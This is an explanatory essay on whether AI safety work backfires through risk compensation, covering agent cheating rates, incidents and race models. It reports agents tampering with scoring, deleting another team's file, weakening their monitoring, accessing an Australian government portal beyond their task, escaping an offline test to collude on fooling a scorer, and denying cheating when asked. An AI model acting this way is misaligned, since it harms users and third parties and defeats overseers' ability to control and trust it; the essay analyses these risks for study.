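Agents also misbehave when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

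OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the highest. At those rates, 78,500 runs of Astra would include as many cases of cheating as 1,000 runs of Gemini, about 628.

Few users will face that exact choice. Comparing successive models from one developer is closer to what happens when people upgrade. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, so someone who switched could run the new model about 3.4 times as often before it produced as many cheating runs as the old one. But the tests were small. Given the margin of error, the rate for Opus 5.5 could be between 1.2% and 7.8%, which puts the factor anywhere from about 2 to 12.

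Use can grow fast enough to cancel these improvements. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If it kept doubling every six weeks and each person used the agent as much as before, growth would cancel a 3.4-fold improvement in about 11 weeks and a 78-fold improvement in about nine months.

These calculations assume that real work resembles the test. Gray Swan averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios, and an average of 0.8% could come from a model that cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the others. If a company's work resembled that one scenario, the agent would cheat 25 times as often as its published score suggests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit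 it when asked.

A good score on one test is also weak evidence that an agent is safe in other ways. Google's Gemini 4 models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions but cheated in 8% to 19.5% of runs, far more often than OpenAI's newest models. A user who gave one of them more freedom because it resisted attacks so well would be relaxing checks still needed to catch cheating. The cheating rate doesn't measure harm either, because deleting another team's file and fooling a scoring program each count as one cheating run. An agent with access to more accounts can do more damage each time it cheats.

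### The incidents at OpenAI

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. OpenAI also disclosed that some agents had weakened the monitoring they were under.

The case that drew the most political attention involved an OpenAI agent that accessed the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. It reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and describes the agent as a research model. OpenAI told the responsible agency 12 weeks later, on 10 September, and said it had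 found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable and that three other government systems may also have been compromised. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and text messages showing that some of the delay was on the government's side, in Canberra.

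This breach required wider access. A model that could only read documents supplied by its users might have done the research badly, but it could not have entered a government portal. The breach doesn't show that the failure rate was unchanged, because the same number of breaches could come from many runs of a reliable agent or a few runs of an unreliable one. It would also count as risk compensation only if OpenAI granted the access because earlier agents had behaved well. OpenAI might instead have granted it because health research is hard to do without the web.

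An incident in July fits the idea of wider access less well, because OpenAI had tried to restrict its agents' access. According to Faisal, the agents were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped from an environment that was meant to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

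Even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, about ten out of 1,200 agents would be expected to cheat. If agents can exchange messages, one that finds a way around a rule can share it with the rest. The harm from each agent may therefore grow with the number running together, an effect that testing agents one at a time would not show.

Public collections of incidents also can't separate the effect of how often agents fail from the effect of how much access they have. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overstepping the task and some deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 reports from users. Nobody has verified these reports, but an AI model rated about 79% of them as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 3.4%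 as severe. People are more likely to report a deleted database than a clumsy email, so the true share of severe cases is probably lower.

Both collections will grow as more people use agents, even if the agents improve. Like the incident reports that California requires, neither includes a count of total use. That count would have to separate agents with access to live systems from those without it. The developers have most of the figures, but OpenAI's disclosures omit them.

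## Rarer failures with larger consequences

Most recorded agent failures did little lasting damage. As developers prevent such failures, people trust agents with more important work. The first serious failure may then come from a more powerful system or one that more people depend on.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system causes 100 small accidents a year, each killing one person, and has a 1% chance each year of a failure that kills 10,000. Expected deaths are 200 a year, half from each source. Safety work then removes 90% of the small accidents. Users respond by relying on the system more widely, which doubles the chance of the large failure to 2%. Expected deaths rise to 210 a year. But in 98 years out of 100 the large failure doesn't happen, and recorded deaths would fall from 100 to 10.

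### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety* (2024), the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that under certain assumptions safety measures do more harm than good. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. She would break a few bones if she fell now but might die if she fell from higher up, so they think it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

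Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

1. *Certain failure*: a safety failure will occur.
2. *Getting worse*: the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison*: we expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. *Common decency*: we shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

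It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. Only the first premise requires certainty. The argument needs higher falls to be worse only on average. A particular high fall might turn out better than a low one, because the ground below the climber may have pillows in some places and spikes in others.

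The argument doesn't apply to every safety measure. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't make it more dangerous, so the second and third premises fail in that case. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a conclusion that is very hard to believe. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Three replies and their answers

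An optimist rejects the first premise and expects safety to improve faster than danger grows. Making disasters rarer isn't enough, because the next one would then come later and involve a more powerful system. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can keep up, because every safety measure depends on fallible people or equipment, such as a regulator, a programmer or an off switch. Near-perfect safety also requires increasingly precise control, while a powerful system can do great damage without it. AI could help build defences, but even if they matched the danger on average, they would sometimes fall behind, and later lapses would do more damage.

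Others object to judging safety work by the first failure. A serious failure may teach people more than a mild one, or the benefits of AI before the disaster may outweigh it. The worst disaster may also come even if smaller ones are prevented. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. You should obviously save it, even though the first successful attack will then be larger.

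Cappelen and colleagues accept the village example but doubt that it applies to AI, because nobody can be sure that the larger disasters will happen anyway. They add that AI that seems safe may attract more money, which would make the final disaster come sooner. In reply to the argument about learning, they say that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, and that people may apply the lessons too slowly to keep up with AI. They think betting on the benefits is too speculative.

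The remaining reply is to contain the damage when a failure happens, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that containment depends on the same fallible people, and that undoing harm is usually harder than causing it. Containment may also make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the expected damage if damage grows at an increasing rate over time. Suppose a failure in year t does t² units of damage, so a failure in year 10 does 100 units. If containment makes the failure equally likely in year 5 or year 15, the average date is the same, but the expected damage rises to 125 units.

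They do concede that it could be a great idea to provide handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber get higher and also let her slow her fall. Some AI safeguards are more like handles than chalk. They allow wider deployment and also help limit the harm from a failure. Because Fable 5 runs on Anthropic's own servers, the company could release it widely and still withdraw it from everyone three days later.

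### Is failure certain?

Failure is certain in the long run if the yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one failure is 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of ever having a failure is only about 2%. The claim that safety depends on fallible people therefore matters to the argument, because it is a reason to expect the risk to stop falling at some point.

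The argument can hold even if the late failure isn't certain. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and end the danger for good, while a late one would kill a million. If safety measures prevent the early failure but leave a probability q of the late one, they reduce expected deaths only if q is below 1%.

The assumption that the early failure ends the danger is much more doubtful. Let r be the chance that people carry on after the early failure and the late one happens anyway. Without the measures, expected deaths are then 10,000 + r × 1,000,000, so the measures save lives if

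q < r + 0.01

If r is 30%, safety measures are worth having as long as they keep the chance of the late failure below 31%. The answer depends mostly on whether an early disaster would protect people from the later one better than the safety measures do.

This weakens the answer about learning. If people learn slowly from failures, r is high, and letting an early failure happen achieves little. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that without safety measures every later system would also fail while it was still weak. But developers keep their chips, their methods and usually their models after a failure, unlike a climber who falls and has to start again from the ground, so their next system could be more powerful whether or not it is safer.

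*AI Safety a Climb to Armageddon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Cappelen and colleagues overlooked a pause, the main safety measure that some campaigners want. A pause doesn't help AI become more powerful before it fails, so the third premise of their argument doesn't hold for it. The objection is weaker than it seems, since Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their argument.

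Two of the three, Cappelen and Hawthorne, left the outcome more open in later work with Goldstein. *AI Survival Stories* examines four ways humanity might survive. In two, AI never becomes extremely powerful, and in another it does but people succeed in aligning it with human values. The paper argues that alignment faces serious obstacles, partly because AI systems may form goals that conflict with human ones. Rory Svarc replied that it hadn't shown that such a conflict would be destructive. None of this rules out a failure that kills 10,000 people, which is far more likely than extinction. But a failure of that size would leave billions of people alive to respond, so the argument can't treat the first failure as the end.

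### The dangerous valley

A more modest argument doesn't need failure to be certain. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that safety work can make a system safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it, but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. The paper calls this range the dangerous valley. A developer won't release a system that is very likely to cause a catastrophe, because the catastrophe would hurt the developer too, and a very safe system does little harm when released. Between these extremes, a developer may want to release a system even when doing so is bad for society, because the developer gets much of the benefit and bears only part of the risk.

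In an invented example, releasing a system earns the developer 10 and benefits society as a whole by 50. A catastrophe would cost the developer 100 and society 10,000. The developer releases the system if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 0.5%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Does the developer release it? | Expected gain or loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 0 |
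| 8% | Yes | −750 |
| 2% | Yes | −150 |
| 0.4% | Yes | +10 |

Safety work that lowers the risk from 20% to 8% does enormous harm here. Lowering it further, to 2%, prevents most of that harm, even though the system is still in the valley. So the same kind of research can be harmful or valuable, depending on whether the developer would have released the system without it. In Trammell's single-developer model, the developer takes more risk even though it bears the whole loss. In the valley, the developer's loss is only a hundredth of society's, which makes the problem worse.

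Guest and colleagues suggest changing the developer's decision as well as the system. If a regulator licensed only systems with a risk below 0.5%, the valley in the example would disappear. They also mention a windfall clause, under which developers share out profits above a very high threshold. If sharing halved the developer's gain, the developer would release the system only if the risk were below 5%, so the valley would be narrower. With better security against theft, fewer people could release a dangerous system on their own.

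The example assumes that the developer knows the risk. Guest and colleagues also worry about a false sense of security, which would lead developers into the valley by accident. They cite a robot that researchers trained with human feedback to grasp objects. It learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. A technique can also work well on today's systems and fail on more capable ones.

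Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, misbehaved publicly in early 2023. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could probably have prevented much of this with existing training methods, but that it may have been good for the world that it didn't. The chatbot did little harm and made many more people aware of the problem, while methods that made it behave might not have worked on later systems. This is the best argument for tolerating small failures, but it depends on the failure being both minor and public, so it is much harder to apply to a failure that kills 10,000 people.

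Despite these worries, Guest and colleagues call alignment work extremely valuable. They think developers and governments can reduce the problems enough to make alignment work very beneficial overall, and they recommend that public funders choose work that reduces large risks over work that mainly makes AI more useful.

### Why people might hold back

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that a technology that is hard to make safe doesn't necessarily hurt many people, because they may adjust their use to how safe it is. If nobody could build aeroplanes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stay on the ground. If designers couldn't stop cleaning robots from killing cats, few people would buy the robots. Carlsmith expects such caution to become more likely as the stakes rise, and notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the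 company about $20 billion directly and much more in cancelled orders.

Trammell illustrates risk compensation with planes, showing that safer planes led to more crashes. Carlsmith uses the same example to show that dangerous planes would have led to very few crashes. Both arguments depend on people being able to see how dangerous a plane is.

Carlsmith therefore worries less about AI systems that behave too badly to be useful than about systems that behave well whenever that is useful, attract users, and then seek power in ways nobody intended. He thinks it may be much easier to build a system of this kind than a truly safe one. If so, removing obvious misbehaviour would remove the warning that makes people hold back, but leave the greatest danger in place. A developer might also see the danger and release the system anyway, to make a profit or to keep up with a competitor.

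### A race between two developers

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a model in 2022 to study how competition changes the effect of safety work. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that, in this model, developers can get more performance at any given time by accepting less safety. A safety breakthrough lets them get the same performance at lower risk, or pursue higher performance to beat their rivals.

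A simplified version with invented numbers reproduces several of the model's results. Two developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each chooses a level of performance, *x*, and its chance of winning is its share of their combined performance. Each unit of performance raises the chance of a disaster by *a*, and each developer would lose 5 in a disaster.

When both are at the same level, a developer that raises its performance slightly increases its chance of winning by 1/(4x) per unit. The extra risk costs it 5a per unit. It stops when the two are equal, so

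x = 1/(20a)

The combined chance of a disaster is about 2ax, which comes to 1/10 whatever the value of a, the risk per unit of performance. If each unit becomes safer, the developers add performance until the combined risk is back at 10%. Each developer then has a 50% chance of winning a prize worth 1 and an expected loss of 0.5 from disaster, so on average they gain nothing by racing.

Now suppose that neither can go above a performance of 10, because more is too expensive or not yet possible.

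| Risk per unit of performance | Performance of each developer | Combined chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.25% | 10 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2% |

The first improvement makes the developers race harder and does nothing for safety. Later improvements have their full effect because the developers have reached their top speed. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety work may help most when developers care little about safety, since they are already going as fast as they can. If most AI companies were close to their top speed, as Trammell thought in 2024, competition would not cancel much of the benefit. But safer technology could encourage researchers to look for ways to go faster.

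Safety work also helps below the ceiling if it lowers a risk that doesn't grow with performance. Suppose each of the two developers' systems carries an extra 2% risk regardless of its performance. Removing that risk doesn't make another unit of performance any safer, so neither developer speeds up, and the combined risk falls by the full four percentage points. Trammell recommends looking for this kind of work.

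The effect also depends on which developer gets the improvement. If the risk again starts at 1% per unit and is halved for only one developer, that developer raises its performance from 5 to about 8.9, and its rival, now less likely to win, drops back to about 4.4. The combined risk falls from 10% to 8.9%. If the rival then gets the same improvement, the race becomes close again and the risk returns to 10%. Sharing safety research can therefore undo some of its benefit, but only under these conditions. If the leader is already at its maximum performance, helping the developer behind can reduce the risk.

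Reducing the prize lowers risk even where safety research does not. In the model, halving the prize halves the combined risk when both developers are below the ceiling, whatever the risk per unit. The prize here is the difference between winning and losing, so it is larger when the competitors are enemies. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of rival states by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that has fallen behind usually waits until it catches up before using a risky technology if the rivalry is moderate. If the rivals are very hostile and the weaker one is fairly capable, it may use the technology without waiting.

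Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) behaved somewhat like this. Those who were behind in the race chose unsafe development more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how often a company would risk a catastrophe, but it supports the idea that competition can make people less careful even when they judge the risk correctly.

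The race model supports a much weaker claim than the one about the climber. In the simplified version, if the two developers start level and get the same improvement at the same time, extra performance at most cancels the safety gain. The full model can produce a net increase in risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions, that the improvement works at every level of performance and that the chance of winning depends on performance in a particular way.

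*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that face a common risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. A safety improvement could therefore start a race that fear had prevented. Whether this would raise the total risk depends on how much safer each step had become.

Competition doesn't always make developers less careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can all change its effect. In the simplified race, a developer's only gain from being safe is a smaller chance of disaster. This leaves out a strong commercial reason for safety, which is that customers may prefer the safer of two systems.

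### Does safety research help the reckless?

Another argument, from 2026, is that technical safety research raises the risk unless advocacy for regulation grows with it. If researchers show that AI companies need an expensive new safeguard but no law requires it, the careful companies adopt it and the reckless ones don't. The careful ones spend more time and computing power on safety and may turn down profitable contracts. They fall behind, and investors move to their rivals. Because better models help build the next ones, a small lead keeps growing, and the most powerful AI then comes from the most reckless company. If regulators make every company adopt the safeguard, the research slows them all down and none falls behind.

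The weakest step in the argument is the claim that caution slows a company down. Safeguards cost money, and Anthropic lost government business when it refused the Pentagon's terms. But safeguards can also bring in business. Anthropic's filters let it sell Fable 5 to the public. It released two more versions within months, so its caution hasn't yet stopped it from competing.

This argument also conflicts with the dangerous valley argument, in which safety research does harm by helping a careful developer release a system sooner, not by slowing that developer down. Both effects can happen, but with different kinds of research. A safety technique that is easy to apply tends to speed up a system's release, while a discovery that systems need a burdensome safeguard tends to delay it. Someone who believes that all safety research backfires needs to explain why the harm outweighs the benefit in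 each case.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) that subsidies for safety-conscious developers don't reliably make AI safer if their rivals are only slightly less careful. A rule that applies to every developer doesn't require identifying the careful ones.

The best general reply is that much safety research measures risk and doesn't by itself lower it. Tests for dangerous abilities, studies of how models deceive people and attempts to break safeguards show developers and governments how dangerous a system is, which can lead them to hold back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

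Measurement can help even if people are right about the risk on average. Suppose five companies could each release a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each would do so if it thought the risk was below 4%. Their estimates are 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. The average is correct, but the company that estimates 2% releases its system. If good tests bring all five estimates close to 10%, no company releases its system. In a race, the most optimistic company is the most likely to release a dangerous system, so reducing disagreement about the risk can greatly improve safety.

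This reply has limits. A measurement can also reassure people, and if the test misses the real danger, it creates the false sense of security that Guest and colleagues describe. A company that knows the risk may still accept it. Researchers who find out why a model deceives people may also learn how to stop it, so the distinction isn't always clear. Still, the reply shows that work that looks like one field can push developers in opposite directions.

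### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

People can count the harm from air strikes, even if armies do it badly. Khan and Gopal could check the official figures by visiting bombed houses. There were enough strikes in Pakistan for researchers to test the effect of a change in the rules. Officials could tighten those rules after early strikes killed too many people.

There might be no such second chance after a catastrophe. A long record without one is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Ten years without a catastrophe can't rule out a yearly risk of about 26% with 95% confidence, and even a hundred years can't rule out about 3%. Researchers therefore have to rely on models, tests and smaller failures, rather than wait for catastrophes to show whether wider use has cancelled a safety gain.

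Smaller failures are useful evidence about a large one only if they share its causes. If an agent deletes files because it misunderstands instructions, better understanding might prevent both small mistakes and some very large ones. But if the catastrophe would come from an AI system that behaves well until it has enough power, a fall in small mistakes is almost no evidence that it has become less likely. Carlsmith points out that planes and rockets don't try to appear safer than they are, and the same is true of bombs. An AI system with harmful goals, however, might have a reason to do well in tests so that people deploy it.

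The damage from a strike also stays mostly where the bomb lands. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking AI to an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads. Engineers learned to build safe planes through many crashes that the world survived, but a facility storing a virus that could kill nearly everyone would have to meet a much higher standard from the beginning. He writes that such a facility should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, though bridges don't need to.

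The comparison with weapons may overstate the risk from AI in one respect. The people who approve air strikes are rarely among those who die in them, so they can gain from a more accurate bomb while civilians bear the risk. A large enough AI catastrophe would kill the developers and their families too, which gives them a strong reason for restraint. But they would bear only a tiny part of the total loss, and competition or misplaced trust could still lead them to take the risk.
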